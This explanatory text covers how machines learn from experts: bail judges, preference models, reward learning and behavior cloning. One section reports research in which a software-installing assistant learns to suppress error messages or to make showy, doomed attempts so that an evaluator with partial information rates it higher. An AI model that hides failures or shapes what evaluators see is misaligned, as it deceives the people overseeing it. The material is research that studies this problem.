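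Suppose 100 defendants of one race have missed court before. The judge releases 50 of them, and 28 of those, or 56 percent, fail to appear. Another 100 defendants of the same race have never missed court. She jails 20 of them and releases 80, of whom 8 fail to appear.

More lenient judges release 95 out of 100 defendants like those in this second group, and 10 of the 95 fail to appear. Even if all 5 they jail would also have failed to appear, the total would be at most 15 in 100. Of the 80 defendants the judge releases, 8 fail to appear, so at most 7 of the 20 she jails, or 35 percent, would have failed to appear.

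She therefore released people with an average risk of 56 percent and jailed people with an average risk of at most 35 percent. No private information could justify this. If she had predicted risk accurately and jailed everyone above some threshold, the people she released would have an average risk no higher than that threshold, and the people she jailed would have one no lower. But if she has some other reason to be lenient toward people who have missed court before, she may be using two different thresholds, which would remove the contradiction.

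Rambachan applied this test to individual judges in New York City and found that at least 20 percent made systematic mistakes. This estimate, which also appears in the article published in 2024, is a lower bound because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes that the data can't prove. Most of the detected mistakes involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, whom the judges treated too similarly.

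This claim is weaker than the one Kleinberg and colleagues make, but it also needs weaker assumptions. Rambachan points out that their comparison of pooled decisions with an algorithm requires that all judges have the same preferences and private information, and that those preferences don't depend on who the defendant is.

Rambachan scored pretrial release policies by a weighted average of failures to appear and people in jail, under the worst assumptions the data allowed about missing outcomes. Replacing judges' decisions only where he had found systematic mistakes never made the score worse and improved it by up to 20 percent. Replacing every decision by those judges could make it up to 25 percent worse, depending on the weights. Automating every decision also discards whatever the judge knew in the cases she decided well.

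### Testing for knowledge directly

A simpler test is possible when outcomes are known whatever the expert decides. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for "algorithmically indistinguishable" cases, which none of the predictive algorithms under consideration can tell apart. If the expert's judgments still predict outcomes among those cases, she is using information that the algorithms lack.

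Suppose 100 patients have identical values for all the data a hospital's algorithms could use, and blood tests later show that 40 of them had a heart attack. Before the results arrive, the doctor marks 50 of the 100 as worrying. If 20 of those 50 and 20 of the others had a heart attack, her marks gave no information about who was having one. If the numbers are 30 and 10, she knew something that wasn't in the data, and the hospital should use a probability of 0.6 for the patients she marked and 0.2 for the rest, instead of 0.4 for everyone. This would lower the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.20.

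The doctor can pass this test even if her own predictions are poor. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes this point about experts who see everything the algorithm sees and something more. If she gave the patients who worried her a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.55, her squared error would be 0.32, worse than the algorithm's 0.24. A hospital that compared only those two errors would stop asking her, and would lose the reduction from 0.24 to 0.20 that comes from adding her judgment to the algorithm.

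Alur and colleagues found that algorithms often do better than people on average, but that human judgment can improve predictions in particular cases that can be identified in advance. A hospital could then ask for the doctor's opinion only in those cases.

The result depends on which algorithms one considers. If a better algorithm could separate the 60 percent group from the 20 percent group using the chart, the doctor may simply have read the chart well. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that, in practice, her judgment should be compared with the best algorithm the hospital can deploy, given its data, computers and staff. By that standard, reading the chart well also counts as a contribution.

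The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues cite is mixed. One study found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and that many doctors decided no better than chance. The doctors might still have had reasons that nobody measured. Another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. In a third, an algorithm's predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

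### Agreement in place of outcomes

Comparing lenient and strict judges works only where judges disagree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, nobody observes what those defendants would do if released. A model trained on released defendants has to extrapolate to this group, and it may do so badly.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose using the decision experts agree on in place of the missing outcome. They assume that experts are probably right when they consistently make the same decision about a certain kind of case.

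They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. A call worker decides whether to investigate, and it is known only for investigated cases whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. The researchers first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. Where it predicted less than a 5 percent chance of investigation, they entered "not removed" as the outcome. They then trained a second model on both the observed and the assumed outcomes.

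On the real data, adding the assumed outcomes did not change the model's overall accuracy, probably because workers rarely agreed strongly enough for a call to need no investigation. The researchers also built a partly artificial version of the data with far more such calls. A model trained only on investigated cases failed badly on the calls that workers had confidently dismissed, and adding the assumed outcomes corrected this. But the researchers had made the dismissed calls harmless when they built this version, so the experiment shows how much the method helps if experts are right and does not test whether they are right.

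Experts can also agree because they share a mistake. Angelova and colleagues found that low-skill judges give too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk. If every judge in a city jailed everyone with such an address, the method would record all of them as people who would have fled. No defendant with an out-of-state address would have been released, so there would be no observed outcomes to reveal the error, and a test that used the same assumed outcomes would count the model's repetition of it as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions and biases to later work.

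Sometimes experts' agreement doesn't reflect a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention defendants in New Hampshire who may be ineligible for release because of the charge against them, such as murder. All judges would jail these defendants because the law requires it, without having to predict whether they would flee. Recording them as people who would have fled treats the legal requirement as if it were the judges' prediction.

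## What do comparisons add to demonstrations?

The studies of bail judges relied on whatever decisions came up in court. An engineer who can question an expert isn't limited to past decisions, and can ask the emergency doctor to compare two plans that no hospital has tried.

### Fitting scores to choices

To fit the scores r in the Bradley-Terry model, a program makes

Σ ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

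as large as possible, where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the chosen plan leads by three points, that comparison adds ln 0.95 = −0.05 to the sum. If it trails by three points, it adds −3.05. The program therefore raises the scores of plans that people choose and lowers the scores of plans they reject, with the largest changes where the current scores made the choice look unlikely.

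With only two plans, the best fit reproduces the observed share of choices. If 60 percent of choices favor A over B, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If 60 percent also favor B over C, then A leads C by 0.81, and the model predicts that 69 percent of people would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them. This lets a program score many plans from a small share of the possible pairs. The prediction may be wrong, since the gaps in people's actual choices don't have to add up.

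Only the gaps matter. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so choices never determine the overall level of the scores.

### Judging what the expert would never do

A program that learns only from recorded behavior has no data on actions missing from the record. Sun and van der Schaar explain that this can prevent it from improving on the expert's demonstrations unless it can also try out actions itself.

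Unlike demonstrations, comparisons can cover actions the expert can't perform or would never choose. The emergency doctor can't perform heart surgery, but she can judge which of two operations left the patient in better condition. She would never send home a patient with obvious signs of a heart attack, or give him a drug he is allergic to. Nobody could learn from her record which of these she considers worse, because it contains neither, but she could answer if asked.

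Unlike recorded decisions, comparisons can reveal her loss parameter without any borderline patients. Suppose someone asks her to choose between a week in which the clinic misses one heart attack and a week in which it treats eight healthy people. If c = 0.1, the losses are 0.9 and 0.8, so she prefers the eight false alarms. If the number of healthy people rises to ten, their loss is 1.0 and she prefers the miss. An observer can conclude from these two answers that she considers a miss between 8 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm. This works only if her answers reflect the values she uses at work.

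### What a 60 percent majority hides

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people. Suppose 60 percent of doctors choose answer A to a medical question and 40 percent choose answer B. At least three situations could produce this result:

| What the doctors want | Share choosing A | Fitted gap | Chance that a doctor gives the same answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
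| Everyone leans slightly toward A and chooses it 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 52% |
| 60% firmly want A and 40% firmly want B | 60% | 0.41 | 100% |
| 20% firmly want A, and 80% have no preference and pick at random | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |

If every doctor leans slightly toward A, a chatbot that always gives A will satisfy nearly all of them. But if 40 percent firmly want B, the chatbot will regularly give those doctors an answer they reject, and it might do better to find out more about who is asking.

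Asking the same doctors twice would help to distinguish these cases if the record showed who gave each answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no better method of estimation can separate the kinds of disagreement when records contain only anonymous choices between two options. It compares this format with one that lets people decline to choose. If only doctors without a preference abstained, 80 percent would abstain in the last case in the table, and none would in the case of two firm camps. But the paper cautions that people who abstain don't necessarily find the options incomparable; a doctor might abstain just because they are tired.

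Asking the doctors for their reasons might also help. If those who chose A said they had a child in mind, and the others said they had an adult in mind, developers could add the patient's age to the question and the disagreement might disappear.

A narrow majority can also mean that the comparison was difficult. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper, choices between two options don't determine how hard each comparison was without further assumptions. But some patterns give a clue. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer A to C, and 60 percent prefer B to C. If C is worse than B, A should beat C by more than it beats B, yet people choose A less reliably against C. Under the models the paper considers, A and C must be harder to compare than A and B.

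### How the fitted scores combine people's preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes information the expert saw that isn't in the record, who answered, which instructions they followed, and any random error in their judgment.

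Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer includes this information, and the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Including it then gives the average user a gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80 percent choose the answer that omits the grant, so that answer gets a score 1.39 points higher. If low-income students gained only 2 units, including the information would instead give the average user a loss of 0.4 units, yet everyone would make the same choices.

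Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The usual method ranks them correctly if the hidden context adds independent random variation to each answer's benefit, with the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Careless slips would roughly meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant doesn't, because it matters greatly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

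They also prove what the usual method does instead. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of votes against the others. Suppose 60 doctors rank three treatments in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Treatment | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
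|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 doctors prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would have won. The 60 doctors also have a reason to lie, because if they all claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 40 percent, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label training data for chatbots have the same kind of incentive.

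The Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average of benefits would. This harms the low-income students, but it can also be an advantage, since a few people with extreme preferences could otherwise determine how the chatbot behaves.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. In one version, a neural network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

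Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

One pair of answers isn't enough to estimate these numbers. A majority of 60 percent fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10, so the program has to use many comparisons with other answers. If A has a wide range, it will sometimes lose to answers that are worse on average and sometimes beat answers that are better.

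The researchers tested the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training chatbots. In half of them, people had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The program had no information about which criterion each person had used. The researchers estimated that the text of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone and 53 percent for the two combined. The drop showed that something relevant was missing from the combined data.

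The researchers also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. The best version of the new method did so for 13 percent when the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range, which penalizes answers that some people would strongly object to. Without that change, the new method did worse than the ordinary model, at 32 percent. These results are for reward models from 2023, and later ones may behave differently.

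The method can't determine why a range is wide, because random errors, different values and different instructions all widen it. It also treats the scores of the two answers as independent, even though the same person judges both. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell described detecting hidden context as the method's main use. Developers who find a wide range should look more closely at the data and try to record more of the context.

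Other researchers keep different people's preferences separate from the start. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden variable for each user. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

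### Do people judge results or decisions?

Comparisons from a single person who never makes careless errors can still be hard to interpret, because we may not know what she is comparing. Suppose two patients each had a 0.30 probability of a heart attack, and both turned out to be healthy. One doctor treated her patient, and the other sent his patient home. A colleague with c = 0.1 looks at both cases and says which went better.

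If she judges results, she prefers the case in which the patient went home, because the other doctor raised a false alarm. If she judges decisions, she prefers treatment, because its expected loss was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for sending the patient home. A program built on the wrong assumption that she was judging results would infer from her preference for treatment that she likes doctors to treat healthy people.

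Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this problem for robots and other systems that make a series of decisions. People usually compare short segments of behavior, and most researchers assume that they prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues instead propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one in which the decisions were closer to the best possible. If the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a segment is

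V(start) − (total reward + V(end)),

where V is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) = −5. In one segment, it takes two steps toward the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the segment that moves toward the goal 98 percent of the time.

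Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge segments by regret, and the program assumes this, unlimited comparisons are enough to work out which policies are best. This isn't always true if people judge by total reward. For example, adding 2 points to the reward for every step turns the penalty of 1 into a bonus of 1. When people compare segments of equal length, both totals rise by the same amount, so every choice stays the same. But a robot that earns a point for every step does best by never reaching its goal. The problem disappears if every attempt lasts the same number of steps, because the robot gains nothing by delaying.

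Comparing results can also hide whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble offers an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10 points. People who always choose the better result will prefer winning to not gambling, and not gambling to losing, whether the win is 9 points or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10.

To find out how people compare segments, the researchers taught participants a delivery-van game and explained its rewards as amounts of money. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had shown that they understood the game. Error was measured as the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's answer. It was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These values are roughly equivalent to giving each answer a probability of 57, 54 and 50 percent, respectively,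 so the regret model was better but still predicted individual answers poorly.

With small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy for the van more often than the total-reward model did, but with large sets both always led to one. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model's results. Without those comparisons, the total-reward model led to a policy that was worse than moving at random.

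The regret model assumes that people recognize good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Knox and colleagues made the best route hard to find, so their participants sometimes violated this assumption. The researchers also suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, depending on their training and how they are asked. If so, someone who collects comparisons from doctors should tell them which to judge.

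### When the evaluator sees less than the system

An expert who demonstrates a task may see more than the learner does, but a person who compares examples of an AI system's work may see less than the system, because it can read web pages, run commands and change files that she never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what the system learns from her feedback in that case.

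In their model, s is the full course of events, G(s) is its true value to the evaluator, and o is what she observes. She forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and estimates the value as

Ĝ(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s).

She then uses these estimates to choose between two observations by the noisily rational rule. If the training program assumes that she sees everything, it learns her estimates instead of the true values, and the system learns to do whatever looks best to her.

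Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, comparing the trained policy with the policy that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the trained policy's work by more on average than she would the best policy's, and the trained policy looks better to her. In overjustification, she underestimates the trained policy's work by less on average than she would the best policy's, but its true value is lower, so the system has given up something she wants in order to make a better impression. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

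Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a program that needs the drivers. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way loses 1 more point. The evaluator sees only a log. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers or hidden a failure.

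Suppose the installation works half of the time, and the evaluator considers these two explanations equally likely. Her estimate for such a log is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, while the true value of a hidden failure is −5. The table shows the average value of each policy, along with a case in which the installation works only 10 percent of the time and the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure at 90 percent:

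| What the assistant does after the drivers | True value, works 50% of the time | Apparent value | True value, works 10% of the time | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half of the time, the best policy is to try it and show any errors. But hiding errors looks better, so the assistant learns to hide them (deceptive inflation). When the installation rarely works, the assistant should stop. But the suspicious evaluator would take the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure, so to show that it isn't hiding anything, the assistant learns to try an installation that will probably fail (overjustification).

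Lang and colleagues prove that, in this model, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided the truly best policy doesn't also look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly. If she knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors, she could infer from a log that didn't mention CUDA that the installation had failed, and she would judge hiding errors accurately. In practice, evaluators don't know the policy of a system that is still in training.

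The software example is deliberately simple and uses a simulated evaluator. For evidence from language models, Lang et al. cite 2024 experiments by Denison et al. and by Wen et al., in which deceptive behavior emerged when evaluators had limited information or time.

### Can the true values be recovered?

Lang and colleagues show that if the training program knew exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation, it could sometimes work backwards from her choices to the true values. Her choices determine her estimate for every observation, up to a constant. The true values are then identifiable, also up to a constant, if any change in the rewards that alters the value of some course of events would also change at least one of her estimates.

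The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices reveal only the average of their values. Success is worth 10 points to her in either case, but her choices would be the same if it were worth 0 with errors shown and 20 with errors suppressed. A program that inferred those values would train the assistant to suppress errors, even though it had modeled her beliefs correctly.

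In another example, the assistant installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for Python. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the assistant stopped there or that it also installed NumPy. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely and estimates the value at 3.5. The program can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs, because a failed NumPy installation leaves a message, and comparing such failures with and without Python shows what Python is worth. If stopping is worth 1, installing both must be worth 6, because the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5.

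Lang and colleagues tested this approach on both examples, with two settings for each. Ordinary training led to the wrong policy in all four cases. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the true values weren't identifiable in that case. They also prove that when the values are identifiable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

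Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to specify, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every file and process on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore represents a belief as a list of how strongly the evaluator thinks the system's behavior showed certain features. In a 2017 experiment, people approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball, because they misread its movement. If the program knew that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, it could treat her approval as approval of holding the ball. This proposal is still theoretical, and using it would require finding out what evaluators believed, which their choices alone don't show.

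Lang and colleagues also suggest changing what evaluators can see. Developers could pay for a few evaluations in which people inspect everything and combine them with many cheaper ones based on partial information. Evaluators could also ask the system what it did, but this would help only if they could get truthful answers.

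## Why can a policy that predicts the expert well still fail in use?

Engineers usually test a clone by holding back some of the expert's recorded decisions and checking how many it predicts. This test covers only situations that the expert got into. When the clone acts for itself, its own decisions lead to new situations, and the hospital or its instruments may also have changed. Researchers call any difference between the situations in the training record and those in use a distribution shift. It can make a clone fail even if it predicted the held-back decisions well.

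### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a policy trained to imitate a driver has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something she wouldn't have done. The probability that it is still on her path after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In most attempts it ends up somewhere she never went, such as the edge of the road, and the record of her driving has no examples of what to do there.

How long a clone's errors keep it off the expert's path depends on whether it can recover. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the path at each step and never returns, it spends an average of 1.3 steps off the path in an attempt of 50 steps, 4.9 in one of 100 and 18.8 in one of 200. Each time the length of the attempt doubles, the number of steps off the path almost quadruples.

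Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical upper limit on this loss. Let T be the number of steps and ε the clone's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and suppose a bad step costs at most 1. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, and that mistake can spoil every step from then on. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

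ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

In some problems the cost really does grow with T², so a better proof couldn't remove the square.

This problem hardly arises when the doctor makes one decision per patient, since a wrong decision about one patient doesn't affect the next patient. It matters when she makes a series of decisions about the same patient, such as adjusting a dose every hour.

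### Asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

More demonstrations may not make a policy fail less often. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game and trained a policy to imitate the steering from the screen image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Extra laps by the expert didn't reduce the policy's falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

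Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples. The clone first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives by itself, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The program adds her answers to the record, trains a new clone on everything collected, and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the clone that performed best in validation. In the kart game, the clone almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

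The same pattern appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The ordinary clone therefore had no examples of standing right next to an obstacle and often got stuck there. A policy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck.

For a policy trained this way, the upper limit on the extra cost becomes

uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert makes every later decision. If a driver could bring the car back within three steps, at a cost of 1 per step, u would be 3. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit would then be 3, while T²ε is 100. But if one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the two formulas give the same limit.

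DAgger also needs an expert who can say what she would do in situations she would normally avoid. A hospital couldn't let a half-trained clone treat patients so that a doctor could correct it afterwards. It could let the clone make suggestions while the doctor decides, but the patients' later condition would then result from her decisions, so the record still wouldn't cover the situations that the clone's mistakes produce. A good simulator would avoid this difficulty, and practice in it can also stop a clone from treating its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew.

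DAgger helps less when earlier decisions have little effect on later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained programs to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. Programs trained the ordinary way got 83.6 percent of letters right, and those trained with DAgger got 85.5 percent. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which an earlier mistake couldn't change.

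### When the length of the task does not matter

The T²ε limit takes the error rate as given, but longer demonstrations also contain more decisions to learn from. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) therefore study how a clone's shortfall depends on the number of demonstrations. They use the standard form of cloning, which maximizes the sum of the log probabilities that the policy assigns to the expert's actions.

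They analyze whole attempts instead of single steps. If the clone has a 5 percent chance of departing from the expert at least once during an attempt, it loses on average at most 5 percent of the total reward available, whether the attempt has 10 steps or 10,000.

Foster and colleagues derive the limits below for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The limits omit constant factors. Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest possible total reward, and K is the number of rules the program can choose from. In the last column, K counts only the rules for a single step.

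| | The clone uses one rule at every step | The clone learns a separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward is at most R | R ln K / n | TR ln K / n |
| Each step earns up to 1 point | T ln K / n | T² ln K / n |

With a single rule and a fixed maximum reward, such as one point for completing the task, T no longer appears. In the bottom row, longer tasks offer more reward, so a policy can lose more of it.

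Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the available policies, questioning the expert during training can't improve on these results. They still expect the reported benefits of methods like DAgger to be real, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too crude to explain them. If the expert's own actions are partly random and every step earns reward, growth with T² can be unavoidable.

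In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks. Task length also made little difference in simplified tests on text generation, although those results were less clear.

These limits assume that the program can represent the expert's policy. That probably wasn't true of the kart, because its steering was a weighted sum of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a person is unlikely to steer by such a formula. A clone that can't represent the expert's policy will sometimes act differently from the expert, however many laps it learns from.

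The same thing happens when the expert sees more than the clone. Song and colleagues derive a limit on how much reward a student program loses when it has to infer a state that its teacher program knows exactly. Suppose the student draws a state from its belief and does what the teacher would do there. If the most likely state has an average probability of 0.99 under that belief at each of 20 steps, the student loses at most 2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.4, where 1 is the highest possible total reward. When the environment is random, some of this error can be impossible to remove. The error from having too few demonstrations shrinks with more demonstrations, so in a large record the clone's inability to express the expert's policy can matter more than the limited data.

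### When small errors grow

A steering angle can take any value, so a clone that predicts angles is slightly wrong at every step. It is therefore certain to depart from the expert somewhere, and the previous argument no longer helps. How well the clone performs depends on whether these small errors grow.

Suppose each command to a robot arm adds an error of 0.1 millimeters. If existing errors shrink by 10 percent per step, the total error never exceeds 1 millimeter. If they grow by 10 percent per step, the first error alone reaches 1.4 meters after 100 steps.

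Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a clone's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where deviations die out both under the expert's control and with no control at all. This can happen when the clone responds smoothly, and without randomness, to the current situation.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose way of reacting keeps her own system stable but would make the other unstable. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the clone is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't match what the expert did. To match her, the clone has to commit to a way of reacting, which makes one of the two systems unstable.

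The result covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment. Some more complicated policies, such as those that use the past as well as the present, can avoid it, but only if the system is known to be stable by itself. Whether or not the system is stable, cloning works when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

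In a simulation of the difficult system, an ordinary clone drifted further and further from the expert's path. Sending no commands, or random ones, produced larger errors at first but ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

These are worst cases, and not every clone with continuous actions will fail. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues simulated also had continuous actions, and its clones did no worse over longer distances.

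### Why robots do better when they look less often

Most robots that learn from demonstrations use action chunking. The policy observes the scene once, predicts a series of actions, and carries out several of them before observing again, sometimes as much as a second later. This helps even though a robot that observes less often is slower to detect its mistakes.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit of chunking to stability. The policy uses no new observations while a chunk runs, so it can't react badly to the results of its own errors, and a stable system has time to damp them. The paper proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. Many robots are stable in this sense because a fast built-in controller moves the arm to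 whatever position the policy specifies.

One proposal for systems that aren't stable by themselves is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the demonstrations also show how the expert responds. In a simulated running task, this did about as well as methods that question the expert repeatedly. It is simpler than DAgger but still needs new demonstrations, and few doctors would agree to random changes in the doses they order.

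Two papers from 2026 dispute that stability is the main reason chunking works in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations per task. They predicted a person's action better from the camera image ten steps earlier than from the current one, which suggests that people react with a delay. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did at least as well as chunking.

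In some other tasks, the delay explained only part of chunking's benefit. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from the current image, from the one before it, and so on. Lazzati and colleagues argue that this makes it work like a group of policies, which is more reliable than a single one. They also used the same network to predict one action at a time from an image delayed by a random amount. This matched chunking in every setting they tried, including on real robots.

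Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, emphasize the expert's memory more. People remember what they have just done and seen, while most robot policies get only the last one or two images. In four simulated tasks, they compared demonstrations from experts who used memory with those from automated experts that reacted only to the current situation. Policies trained on the reactive experts' demonstrations did best when they received a new observation after every action.

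In a furniture-assembly task, the researchers also tried to reduce compounding errors directly, with a version of DAgger. This changed the best chunk length much less than removing the expert's memory did. When the policies had a long enough history, carrying out several actions between observations no longer helped, and the policies that observed most often did best.

These results conflict with one from Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped even when the expert reacted only to the current situation and the clone could see everything. Zeng and colleagues, who used at least 200 demonstrations per task, suggest that the clone in that experiment had too little training data, which would have made its errors compound more. Both groups may be right about their own experiments if stability matters more when data are scarce. If chunking helps with larger datasets mainly because of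 memory, it is mostly a way of coping with unrecorded context, namely what the demonstrator remembers.

### A cue that follows the decision

Clones given a longer history have often performed worse, even though a longer history is the obvious remedy. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain why with the example of two clones learning to drive a car. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other sees only the road. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

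Such a bad rule can still pass a test. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each. The light comes on one frame after she starts braking and goes off one frame after she stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for one frame at the start and one at the end of each stop, so it is right in 99 percent of frames. But a car that follows this rule will never start braking on its own, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. If someone pressed the brake, the car would never release it. Shao and colleagues mention that researchers also call this the latching problem.

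Hospital records could cause a similar failure. Suppose a nurse requests a bed in the cardiac unit as soon as the doctor decides to treat a patient for a heart attack, and the database stores the request with the patient's other data. A clone could predict the doctor's decisions almost perfectly from the bed requests. In use, it would have to decide before anyone had requested a bed, so it would treat nobody.

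De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in several simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the clone's input. In the video game Pong, they displayed that action as a symbol in a corner of the screen. The clone trained with the symbol predicted decisions held back from training better than the clone trained without it, but it played worse.

They also cite an experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game. A clone given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The past positions contained useful information, but they also showed what the driver had just been doing, and drivers usually continue doing it.

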